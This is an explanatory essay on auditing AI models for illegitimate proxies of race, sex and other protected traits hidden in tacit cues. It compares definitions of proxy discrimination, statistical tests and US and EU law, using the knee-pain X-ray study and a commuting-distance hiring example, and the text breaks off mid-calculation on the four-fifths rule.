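# Auditing AI models for illegitimate proxies hidden in cues no one can describe

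## Cues people cannot describe, and how models learn them

An audit for hidden proxies checks whether a trained AI model's decisions depend on a protected attribute, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which law or ethics restricts decisions. This is difficult because the attribute may affect decisions in a way that no one designed or can identify. Many models now learn directly from X-rays, camera footage or résumés, and part of their success comes from tacit cues, which are signals that improve a model's or a person's judgement but that no one can state as a rule. Some tacit cues are good evidence, while others stand in for race or sex, or for an accident of the training data such as which hospital took the scan.

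People rely on tacit cues too. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (2009 edition) that "we can know more than we can tell". In an earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that almost any description of an acquaintance's face fits millions of other people, yet we can tell the acquaintance from all of them at a glance. He also cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at volunteers and followed some with an electric shock. The volunteers came to expect the shock at the right moments, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. Experts may therefore describe a tacit cue wrongly, or be unable to describe it at all.

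Radiologists reading mammograms respond to a cue they cannot describe. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms, each of one breast, for half a second each. The specialists scored each image from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal). The study summarised the scores by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median reader reached about 0.81 on images that contained a cancer and about 0.65 on images of the healthy breast of women with cancer in the other breast. On older mammograms with no visible sign of the cancer that doctors later found, the figure was 0.555, barely above chance, though 20 of the 23 readers beat chance. Breast density, an obvious candidate for the cue, did not differ significantly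 between the groups of images. In earlier work that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists could tell abnormal from normal images at a glance but did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality lay. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, replicated the effect and also found it weak.

### Modular systems and integrated models

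When engineers build a system from separate parts, they decide what each part passes to the next, and they can inspect what was passed when a cue goes wrong. In the classical design for self-driving cars, for example, a perception module detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, a prediction module works out where they will go, and a planning module chooses the car's path (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). The modules exchange information an engineer can read, such as a box around a pedestrian or a predicted trajectory. If the car brakes on an empty road, the engineer can check whether perception reported an obstacle that was not there or the planner overreacted to a correct report. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this ability to pinpoint the faulty module as the design's main advantage. A perception module is usually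 a trained network and may use tacit cues of its own, but people can still compare its output with the road.

An integrated model is one trained network that goes from raw input to decision, with no hand-designed intermediate steps to inspect. Writers on driving call this approach end-to-end. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes it as replacing connected modules with a single learned one. Developers accept the loss of visibility because many things a good driver does are hard to write down. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company's modular code had been much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

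The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) warns that a network running from pixels to steering commands risks "black box failures", and it uses a separate onboard system to check every trajectory its main system proposes. Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that competitors increasingly rely on single end-to-end systems, so Waymo has a commercial interest in the warning. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, a model that is trained end to end but still outputs objects and road elements that software can check. The model's components also exchange embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, so a cue no one has described can pass between them alongside the readable outputs.

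The training procedure explains why an integrated model picks up such cues at all. The developer supplies examples with known answers and a loss function, a formula that turns the model's errors into one number. The training program then works out how the loss would change if each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

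new weight = old weight − step size × rate of change of the loss with that weight

The program repeats this over the whole dataset many times. The rule doesn't depend on what a signal means or whether it has a name, so a textbook sign of disease and a faint texture that no doctor has noticed are treated the same if they reduce the error equally. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that classifiers in general learn whatever features separate the categories in their training data, whether or not those features define the categories.

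### The knee-pain study

Sometimes the unnamed signal is better than the named ones. Emma Pierson and colleagues showed this in 2021 with X-rays of arthritic knees. They set out to explain why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists have graded as equally severe. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grading misses something inside it. The answer matters for treatment, because surgery and physical therapy can only help with causes in the knee. The standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago on white British patients.

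The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had the disease or ran a high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues used 4,172 of its patients. They trained a network on 25,049 observations (one knee at one visit) from 2,877 patients and kept back 11,320 observations from the other 1,295 for testing. Earlier measures of severity took the radiologist's judgement as the truth. This network's main target was the pain score that the patient reported, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower means worse. Its loss function was

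(reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σⱼ (scored feature j − predicted feature j)²

The second term, weighted by λ, covers 19 features that radiologists already score, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. This term steered the network toward medically meaningful parts of the image. The network's only input was still the X-ray.

The researchers regressed pain on race and severity to see how much of the racial gap in pain each severity measure explained. This gave them the gap that remained between Black and other patients with the same severity. They did the same for income and education.

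| Gap in pain score between | With no severity measure | After allowing for the radiologists' grade | After allowing for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
| Patients with incomes below and above $50,000 | 4.2 points | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

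The 95% confidence interval for the 43% runs from 33% to 56%, well above the interval for the radiologists' grade (3% to 16%). Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network's score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade accounted for 10%.

Pierson and colleagues tested whether the network simply recognised Black patients from their X-rays and predicted more pain for them. Without controls, a one-point difference in predicted pain was associated with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. Controlling for race, income and education reduced this only to 0.83 points, and the network also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade within each racial, income and education group. Controlling instead for recruitment site, date of imaging, age, sex, body mass index and several other variables reduced it to 0.77 points. They then retrained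 the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, accounting for the network's predictions still reduced the racial gap in pain by 31%, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grade.

No one knows what the network detected. The 19 familiar features together accounted for 73% of the variation in its score, but controlling for them did not weaken the score's link with pain, so the score also reflects something relevant to pain that radiologists do not record. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the study offers no causal explanation for placing the source of the disparity inside the knee. The size of the improvement depended on the training set. Networks trained on a diverse set of patients shrank the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did, while a network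 trained on equally many patients, none of them Black, shrank it only 2.3 times as much.

The cue is therefore tacit, but there is a good case that it is legitimate. It tracks the patient's own pain, including within racial groups, and comes from an image of the joint that a surgeon would treat. Using it could also change who gets treatment. In a simulation that replaced the radiologists' grade with the network's score, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery rose from 11% to 22%. An auditor who rejected every cue that nobody could describe would have rejected this one and kept the radiologists' grade, which is older and less equal.

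Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used the same Osteoarthritis Initiative X-rays to train models that "predicted" whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans, although knees do not contain that information. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, explained that such models exploit differences in X-ray equipment and between clinical sites. Heatmaps for the bean model appeared to show which parts of the knee mattered, but *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls them spurious. The heatmap from Pierson and colleagues likewise deserves little weight. Their regression with site and date and their test on unseen sites are much better evidence, although all five sites belonged to one research project and ordinary hospitals may differ more from one another.

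### Shortcuts and proxies

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues collected many examples in 2020 and built a toy one. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons swapped corners, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Both rules fitted the training pictures perfectly, so the network had no way to learn from them which rule its makers wanted.

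Their medical example has the same structure. A model detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The move to new hospitals is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Ordinary testing misses the problem because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts, and the shortcut works in both. Geirhos and colleagues also found little reason to expect that larger datasets alone would fix the problem. Six years later, *SHORTKIT-ML* lists current cases in medical imaging, including models that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to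 treat it.

A proxy is an input, or a pattern across inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute and influences the decision. Proxies and shortcuts overlap, but a proxy can still predict well under distribution shift. If recruiters everywhere favour men, a model that infers an applicant's sex will keep predicting the recruiters' choices correctly. Accuracy on new data therefore doesn't show that a proxy is legitimate, and the grounds for calling it wrong must come from outside the data.

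The obvious remedy is to delete the protected attribute from the inputs. Amazon's experimental hiring tool shows why this fails. It learned from past human decisions and came to prefer men, and removing applicants' names would not have helped, Geirhos and colleagues report, because the model could infer gender from other details such as the names of all-women colleges. The reason is a matter of probability. Write Y for the outcome the model predicts, A for the deleted attribute and x for everything left in the file. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is then

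E[Y | x] = Σₐ P(A = a | x) × E[Y | x, A = a]

The best prediction from the remaining inputs is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how probable each group is given those inputs. Suppose past recruiters hired 30% of men and 10% of equally qualified women, and half of the applicants are women. For a résumé with no hint of sex, the best prediction is 20%. If the résumé names a women's college, all the weight moves to the prediction for women, which is 10%. Training pushes the model toward that lower figure even though the data has no column for sex. Deleting an attribute works only if the remaining inputs reveal nothing about it, or if the outcome does not depend on it once those inputs are known.

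Image data often has no column to delete, and models can detect even a patient's race from a scan. Removing one cue may lead a model to use another. When Hill and colleagues tried to remove the misleading signals from their knee images, the models learned other hidden patterns. Dartmouth Health described the attempts as "only marginally successful".

### What an audit measures

A model encodes an attribute if its internal features, the numbers it computes between input and output, contain information about that attribute, whether or not the information affects the output. A knee model encodes sex if those numbers differ systematically between men's knees and women's. Researchers usually detect encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the model's frozen internal features. If a probe distinguishes women's X-rays from men's with an AUROC of 0.95, the model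 strongly encodes sex.

Reliance is how much a model's output changes when someone alters or removes a piece of information. If painting over the metal token on a chest X-ray cuts the predicted chance of pneumonia from 60% to 20%, the model relies on the token. A model can encode information without relying on it, since a network may compute much that never affects its output. A probe alone therefore cannot show that a model relies on the information it encodes.

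The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model calls positive. If it flags 50 of 1,000 healthy patients, the rate is 5%. Auditors need this rate as well as AUROC because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases. Brennan and colleagues note that a radiologist who scores every image too high keeps the same AUROC. Similarly, if a model scores every member of one group too high, the AUROC computed within that group stays the same, but more of the group's healthy members will cross the threshold for a biopsy.

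An audit puts these measures to work in the following order:

1. Fix an outside standard, a criterion of relevance from physics, biology or the content of a job, before seeing any results.
2. Establish what the law allows, and obtain the model and data that record the protected attribute.
3. Measure encoding with probes.
4. Test reliance, for example with matched-input tests, which compare the model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in the detail under suspicion.
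5. Try to put the cue into words, and check the description against the model's behaviour.
6. Keep the cue, remove it, or refuse to use the model.

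## Deciding what makes a useful cue illegitimate

An auditor who looks for a link between a model's cues and race, sex or age will almost always find one. Hinsch (2026) observes in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that any dataset rich enough to hold most of the relevant information will almost inevitably contain proxies for every protected attribute. Large samples make the problem worse, because even trivial correlations become statistically significant. Among 100,000 job applicants, a correlation of 0.01 between a cue and sex would pass the usual significance tests, although the cue would account for only 0.01% of the variation in sex.

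Correlation with a protected attribute therefore can't be enough to make a cue illegitimate, or nearly every useful model would fail the audit. The auditor needs a narrower standard and should write it down before running any tests. People can argue that almost any cue is relevant. For example, they can say that living near the office shows commitment or that living far away shows determination. An auditor who picks the standard after seeing the results can use such arguments to excuse the cues a client wants to keep.

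### Two separate faults

A cue can go wrong by tracking a protected attribute, by failing outside the training setting, or both.

| | Works outside the training setting | Fails outside the training setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not track a protected attribute** | A car's model brakes for an obstacle in its lane | A pneumonia model reads the metal token that identifies the hospital, and the hospitals serve similar patients |
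| **Tracks a protected attribute** | A hiring model marks down graduates of women's colleges, and recruiters everywhere favour men | The pneumonia model reads the same token, but one hospital serves mostly Black patients |

Testing on data from new places will expose the cues in the right-hand column but not the hiring model. Not every cue in the bottom row is wrong to use. The knee network scored Black patients differently from others, and there is a good case that this was because their knees differed. The hard part is deciding which cues in the bottom row are illegitimate.

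### An example: commuting distance

The law review article *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious", and several rival definitions exist. An invented example makes them easier to compare. *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (Swisher, 2026) lists commuting distance among the features that hiring tools score. Suppose an employer wants staff who will stay at least a year, and 500 white and 500 Black people apply. Because of where people can find housing, 300 of the white applicants live nearby but only 200 of the Black applicants do. A hiring model recommends everyone who lives nearby and nobody else, which is 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants.

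Distance from work might, for very different reasons, predict which employees stay. In the long-journey case, travel wears people out, so 80% of nearby staff stay but only 60% of distant staff do, whatever their race. In the hostile-workplace case, supervisors treat Black employees badly, so 80% of white staff stay but only 60% of Black staff do, wherever they live. Nearby staff still stay slightly more often than distant staff in the hostile workplace (72% against 68%), but only because a larger share of them are white.

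### Why the cue predicts

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) judge a cue's legitimacy by why it is useful. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that harms a protected group and is useful "at least in part" because it singles out that group. A practice can meet this definition even if nobody intends it to or knows that it does.

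Their main example is a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns to give African Americans better access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely than other people to have a family connection to those cancers. If the insurer's analysts added each applicant's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting anything, so it is a proxy for genetic information. If they added race instead, membership would probably predict claims as well as before. Membership is therefore not a proxy for race on this account, even though the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers.

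The same check separates the two hiring cases. In the long-journey case, distance predicts retention equally well within each racial group, so it is not a proxy for race. In the hostile-workplace case, distance does not predict retention within either group, so it is a proxy. The check also works for tacit cues, because an analyst can enter a model's score into a regression without knowing what produced the score. Pierson and colleagues did this with the knee network.

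Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that the account misses a case close to redlining, the old practice of refusing to serve Black neighbourhoods. A bank's model uses zip codes to predict repayment and so turns away disproportionately many Black and Latino borrowers. Zip code also carries information about wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment after the analyst controlled for race, and Hellman concludes that it would not count as a proxy. That reading requires the cue to predict *only* because of its link with the group, which is stricter than Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part". Under their wording, zip code is a proxy if even a small part of its usefulness comes from race. But very many cues would then qualify wherever race predicts the outcome, and someone would have to set a limit on how large that part can be.

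Hellman doubts that any definition of this kind can be defended as the single correct one. People use the word "proxy" for at least three relationships. One is statistical, as in Prince and Schwarcz. Another is historical. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds that a feature is a proxy when past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. The third is intentional, and US constitutional law relies on it. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, nearly 98% of whom were men, was not intentional sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women.

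Hellman argues that the practical question is whether we ought to treat the cue as if it were the protected trait. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman thinks discrimination occurs when a trait causes worse treatment, and that traits such as race and sex deserve protection because sorting by them tends to demean people. A model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is using a proxy for sex, because excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Zip code is a less clear case, and its racial meaning comes from the history of redlining. Being the first in one's family to finish college is not a proxy for race, even if a university favours such applicants in order to admit more Black and Latino students.

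This explains well why people who agree on the facts still disagree about proxies. It probably implies that commuting distance is not a proxy in either hiring case, since a long journey has an everyday meaning that has little to do with race. The account is harder to apply to tacit cues. If a model rejects applicants because of a faint pattern in their interview videos, the pattern has no public meaning, however closely it correlates with race. The pattern might acquire race's meaning once an audit exposes the connection, but the auditor would still need some other criterion to find that connection.

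### How the cue reaches the decision

A different approach traces how information about the protected attribute reaches the output. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) search a model's code for an intermediate calculation that is both associated with the protected attribute and influential on the output. They measure association from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two are statistically independent and 1 means each determines the other. They measure influence as the probability that the output changes when one person's result for that calculation is replaced with another person's.

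They require association in both directions because a one-way test would flag most trained models. If a model has enough inputs, those inputs together will predict almost any protected attribute. The two-way requirement limits the definition to a particular calculation that behaves like the attribute itself.

Looking inside a model can reveal discrimination that isn't apparent from its decisions. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that offers loans in mostly white zip codes to applicants who are keen to borrow, and in mostly Black zip codes only to applicants who are not. If half the applicants in each area are keen, both groups have a 50% approval rate, but the Black applicants who want loans don't get them. An auditor who reads the code can find the step that sorts zip codes by race.

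They also tried the method on real data. They deleted gender from a dataset of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict incomes above $50,000, as if a bank were using it to approve loans. The tree first split people by relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". In a dataset of 125 Japanese credit applications, the first split was by joblessness, which had an association of 0.020 with gender. A bank can defend joblessness as relevant to repayment much more easily than it can defend "wife". The software can't make that distinction, so Datta and colleagues pass each finding to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice people who decide whether the use is acceptable.

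In the hiring example, distance has an association of about 0.015 with race and an influence of 0.5. Both figures are the same in the long-journey and hostile-workplace cases, so whether distance counts as an illegitimate proxy depends on the chosen thresholds and on the people acting as the oracle. The method also needs full access to the model, and it can miss many weak proxies that add up to a strong one. Datta and colleagues say that a deep network written out in their format would be prohibitively large. Their definition is therefore useful for an integrated model, but their search method is not workable.

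Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, draw the routes as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. They start with a well-known dispute over admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they did slightly better than men. Gender affected admission through department choice. If we accept that route as fair, department choice is what they call a resolving variable.

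They then describe two attitudes an auditor might take. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. A benevolent auditor accepts every path unless it passes through a variable labelled as a proxy. They define the absence of proxy discrimination as

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

where R is the model's output, P is the proxy, and "do" means that someone sets the proxy's value rather than merely observing it. If home address is the proxy, moving applicants from one address to another, with all the knock-on effects of the move, must leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

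In the hiring example, race affects where people live, which determines the distance, and the distance determines the recommendation. A sceptic objects unless someone has declared distance a resolving variable, while a benevolent auditor objects only if someone has labelled distance or address a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that both labels are choices. Their scheme is useful because it makes the auditor state those choices in advance, but it requires a correct causal graph, and a cue that nobody has identified will not appear on one.

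### What the output reveals

Swisher's proposal needs neither a causal graph nor a named cue. It measures how much a model's output reveals about a protected characteristic, using mutual information:

mutual information = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

X is the characteristic, such as race, and Y is the model's output. H(X) is the uncertainty about a person's characteristic before anyone sees the output, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after. The result is 0 bits if the two are independent. With two equally large groups and a yes-or-no output, the maximum is 1 bit, reached when the output fully reveals a person's group. Swisher's example is a model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which comes to 0.278 bits. Swisher suggests a ceiling of, say, 0.1 bits, or 10% of the maximum. A model above the ceiling would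 be presumed discriminatory. Its user would then have to show that there is a compelling reason for the higher figure and that no less discriminatory design would achieve the objective.

The test suits an audit of tacit cues because it evaluates the model as a whole, so nobody has to find the feature responsible. However, the suggested ceiling of 0.1 bits is lenient. Swisher likens it to the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. In the commuting example, Black applicants are selected at 67% of the white applicants' rate, so the model would fail the four-fifths rule, yet its output carries only 0.029 bits about race, well under the ceiling. If two groups are the same size and a model recommends half of all their members, it reaches the ceiling only when it recommends about 68% of one group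 and 32% of the other.

The mutual information falls further when an employer is selective. Suppose a model recommends 25 of 500 white applicants and none of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information is about 0.025 bits, a quarter of the ceiling, even though the model has excluded every Black applicant. Most people in both groups were rejected, so knowing that someone was rejected barely helps in guessing their race. The figure is exactly zero for the bank that lends to the wrong people in Black neighbourhoods.

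Medicine exposes the opposite error. Take a disease that affects 250 of 500 patients in one group and 50 of 500 in another, and a model that diagnoses every patient correctly. Its output carries about 0.147 bits about group membership, so the model is presumptively discriminatory. Now take a worse model that misses half the cases in the harder-hit group. It diagnoses 125 patients there and 50 in the other group, and its figure drops to 0.029 bits, comfortably under the ceiling. A developer could pass the test by failing the patients who most need the diagnosis. (A rare disease causes no such trouble: if it affects 1% of one group and nobody in the other, a perfect diagnosis carries only 0.005 bits.)

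Swisher has answers to some of this. The proposal's list of fields doesn't mention medicine, but the list isn't meant to be complete, and thresholds could differ by field. A hospital could also rebut the presumption, and one with a flawless test should succeed. But it would do so by showing that its diagnoses match the disease, which is an argument from biology and not from the mutual-information figure.

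One could build that argument into the measure by calculating the mutual information separately among the sick and among the healthy. Both figures are zero for a flawless diagnosis. This works only if the record of who is sick is accurate. In hiring, if past recruiters' choices are treated as the truth, a model that perfectly copies biased recruiters also scores zero.

As Swisher summarises *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), Fagan would favour the available decision tool with the weakest "proxy power", with a legal cap on the amount allowed. Comparing tools adapts better to different fields than setting one fixed ceiling does. Someone must still decide which tools work well enough to be compared, or a diagnostic model that misses half the cases might be chosen because its proxy power is weakest.

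### Accuracy as a justification

All these criteria assume that a cue can be accurate and still be wrong to use. Hinsch disputes this as far as the fairness of the procedure is concerned. Hinsch argues that people judging applicants look for qualities that bear on the job, whereas in a statistical model a feature only has to correlate with the outcome to be relevant. On this view, even gender may count for or against a candidate if it is predictive. Fairness requires that people face an equal risk of misjudgement, which Hinsch measures by predictive values. The share of correct predictions should be the same in every group, both among the people a model flags and among those it clears.

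The strongest part of the argument concerns the rival measure, the false positive rate. Suppose a credit model is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and in each group 80% of the people it flags default and 80% of the people it clears repay. In the first group 500 people default, and the model flags 500. In the second 260 default, and it flags 100. The false positive rate is 20% in the first group and under 3% in the second, although the predictions are equally reliable in both. Hinsch argues that this difference follows from the groups' default rates and does not indicate a biased procedure. A lender deciding on a new applicant has the model's prediction but doesn't know whether that person will repay, so the predictive value is the figure that fits the lender's situation.

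For Hinsch, even an accurate procedure must have a legitimate purpose, place a proportionate burden on individuals, and produce results that fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society. These limits matter because some objections to a model grow stronger as it becomes more accurate. One contributor to *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness Nov 2020* (2020) argues that where injustice has shaped who has merit, a procedure that identifies merit accurately will carry forward more of that injustice than a more random procedure would.

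Accuracy also depends on what the model predicts. Swisher describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores because it treated past spending as a measure of medical need. It could have predicted spending perfectly in every group and still misjudged who was ill. Auditors should check for equal predictive values, but that check can't establish whether the outcome in the training data was the right one to predict.

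### Where the criteria disagree

| Criterion | Long-journey case | Hostile-workplace case |
|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Not a proxy for race | Proxy for race |
| Hellman | Probably not a proxy | Probably not a proxy |
| Datta and colleagues | Association 0.015, influence 0.5; people decide | Same |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, sceptical view | Objectionable unless distance is a resolving variable | Same |
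| Kilbertus and colleagues, benevolent view | Acceptable unless distance or address is a labelled proxy | Same |
| Swisher | 0.029 bits; no presumption of discrimination | Same |
| Hinsch | Fair procedure: 80% of recommended applicants stay in each group | Unfair procedure: 80% of recommended white applicants stay, but 60% of recommended Black applicants |

Only Prince and Schwarcz's test and Hinsch's separate the two cases, because only they compare how well the cue predicts within each group. The two tests give different results if the model improves. In the hostile workplace, a model that inferred each applicant's race from other details could forecast an 80% chance of staying for white applicants and 60% for Black applicants, and it would be right about both groups. Those forecasts pass Hinsch's procedural test, but under Prince and Schwarcz's they are a clear case of proxy discrimination.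 I think Prince and Schwarcz's test gives the better answer, since the forecasts are accurate only because the supervisors behave badly, and an employer who acts on the forecasts penalizes applicants for that behavior.

In the long-journey case, Black applicants may live further away because of past housing discrimination. On Johnson's historical definition, that could make distance a proxy even though the journey does wear people out. The figures in the table don't show whether the employer should be held responsible for that history.

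### Why the data cannot supply the standard

More data can't settle these disputes, as the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues shows. In that example, the feature that matters (C) is shape, and the feature that merely accompanies it (S) is position. As long as C and S match in every example, no amount of data from the same settings can distinguish a model that uses C from one that uses S.

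To tell C from S, someone has to find a setting where the two aren't correlated, run an experiment that varies one without the other, or know enough about the world to say which one matters. Finding a new setting helps with many shortcuts, but with a proxy, C and S may be correlated in every setting.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the cues need not match perfectly. Let A be a person's group and Y the outcome, each coded as +1 or −1, and let X₁ and X₂ be two measured features. Write σ(z) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. They construct two worlds:

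- In one, group influences X₁, and X₁ alone sets the chance of a positive outcome, σ(2X₁). The other feature is simply X₂ = X₁ − A.
- In the other, group influences the outcome directly, with a chance of σ(2A) that it is positive. X₂ is the outcome plus random noise, and X₁ = A + X₂.

With a suitable distribution for X₁ in the first world, the two worlds produce identical data, and the best possible score in both is X₁. If we have agreed that X₁ is an acceptable route, the score is unobjectionable in the first world, because group matters only through X₁. In the second world, the best score amounts to adding the person's group to X₂. An auditor cannot tell which world the model is in from correlations, error rates or any other statistic calculated from the data.

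The theorem shows that data can't settle the question in general. But its construction relies on an exact cancellation that causal researchers often assume doesn't occur, and under that assumption data can sometimes reveal the difference. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors. In any case, the assumption is a claim about the world that the auditor brings to the data.

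Even complete causal knowledge would not fully settle which cues are legitimate. In the hostile workplace, race affects who stays because of how the supervisors behave. A perfect experiment would confirm that effect, but it would still be wrong to hold it against an applicant. An outside standard therefore needs both a factual claim about what bears on the task and a judgement about which influences may count.

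For commuting distance, such a standard can be short. If a hospital needs on-call staff who can arrive within 30 minutes, the model may use an applicant's ability to do so, but any further preference for people who live close needs its own justification. If the job is entirely remote, the model may not use any information about where the applicant lives.

A tacit cue can't appear on a list of permitted features, so the standard has to describe how a legitimate cue would behave. For the knee network, an auditor could have required in advance that the signal come from the joint, that it predict pain within each racial group, and that it continue to do so at sites not included in the network's training data. The study by Pierson and colleagues gives good evidence that the  signal meets the second and third requirements, but weaker evidence that it meets the first, because the cue remains unidentified.

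## Law, data and access: what an audit needs before it starts

Pierson and colleagues could test the knee network thoroughly because they knew every patient's race and income, had the pain scores and could retrain the network. The auditor of a commercial model usually starts with much less data and access. The law also determines which disparities an organisation must justify and sometimes which data anyone may collect.

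### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that comparing outcomes between groups is a statistical method, not a third kind of discrimination. Such comparisons can also be evidence of intent, so an audit's figures have some legal value even where disparate-impact claims are unavailable.

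Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A disparate-impact case under it has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer may defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

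Lending law has used a similar test. Fagan imagines a bank that predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both predict default only because they indicate divorce, and lenders may not refuse credit because of marital status. If military service predicted default equally well and had no connection with divorce, the bank could switch to it without losing accuracy. But the law generally leaves the rejected borrower to find that substitute. Fagan would keep that burden on borrowers, provided that they can get data for testing.

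### When nobody can name the criterion

The first step is hard to apply to a trained model. Swisher argues that if an algorithm uses a hundred features, the disparity may come from their interaction rather than from any single feature. An integrated model that scores interview videos doesn't even have a list of features.

Title VII partly addresses cues that no one can describe. Since 1991 it has let a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A trained network fits that description well, and an auditor can measure the disparity it produces without finding the cue. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has no equivalent provision, and it gives employers an easier defence by letting them show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

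The unnamed cue causes more trouble at the later steps. An employer can show that the model's scores predict which staff stay, but the scores of a model that exploited the hostile supervisors in the commuting example would predict that too. The applicant can't propose removing a cue that no one has found, so they would have to produce a different model, which takes data and money.

EU law instead distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected attribute. It doesn't require intent, and employers can justify it only under narrow exceptions, though these are wider for age. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Employers can justify it if they have a legitimate aim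 and their means are appropriate and necessary. A practice is not necessary if a milder one would achieve the same aim, so this test partly overlaps with the American search for an alternative.

Some proxies count as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990) the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since employers can refuse only women for that reason. A faint pattern that correlates with sex would normally fall under the rules on indirect discrimination. *Danfoss* (1989) may be more useful for cues no one can describe. It concerned a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell how the company set their wages. Once the women showed that they earned less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning would put the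 burden of proof on an employer who cannot explain a model's scores, although in *Danfoss* people set the wages, not a model.

### The four-fifths rule and small samples

The four-fifths rule, with its threshold of 0.80 for the ratio between two groups' selection rates, dates from 1978, when US agencies put it into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Suppose a model recommends 48 of 80 men and 12 of 40 women:

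men: 48 / 80 = 60%
women: 12 / 40 = 30%
ratio: 30 / 60 = 0.50

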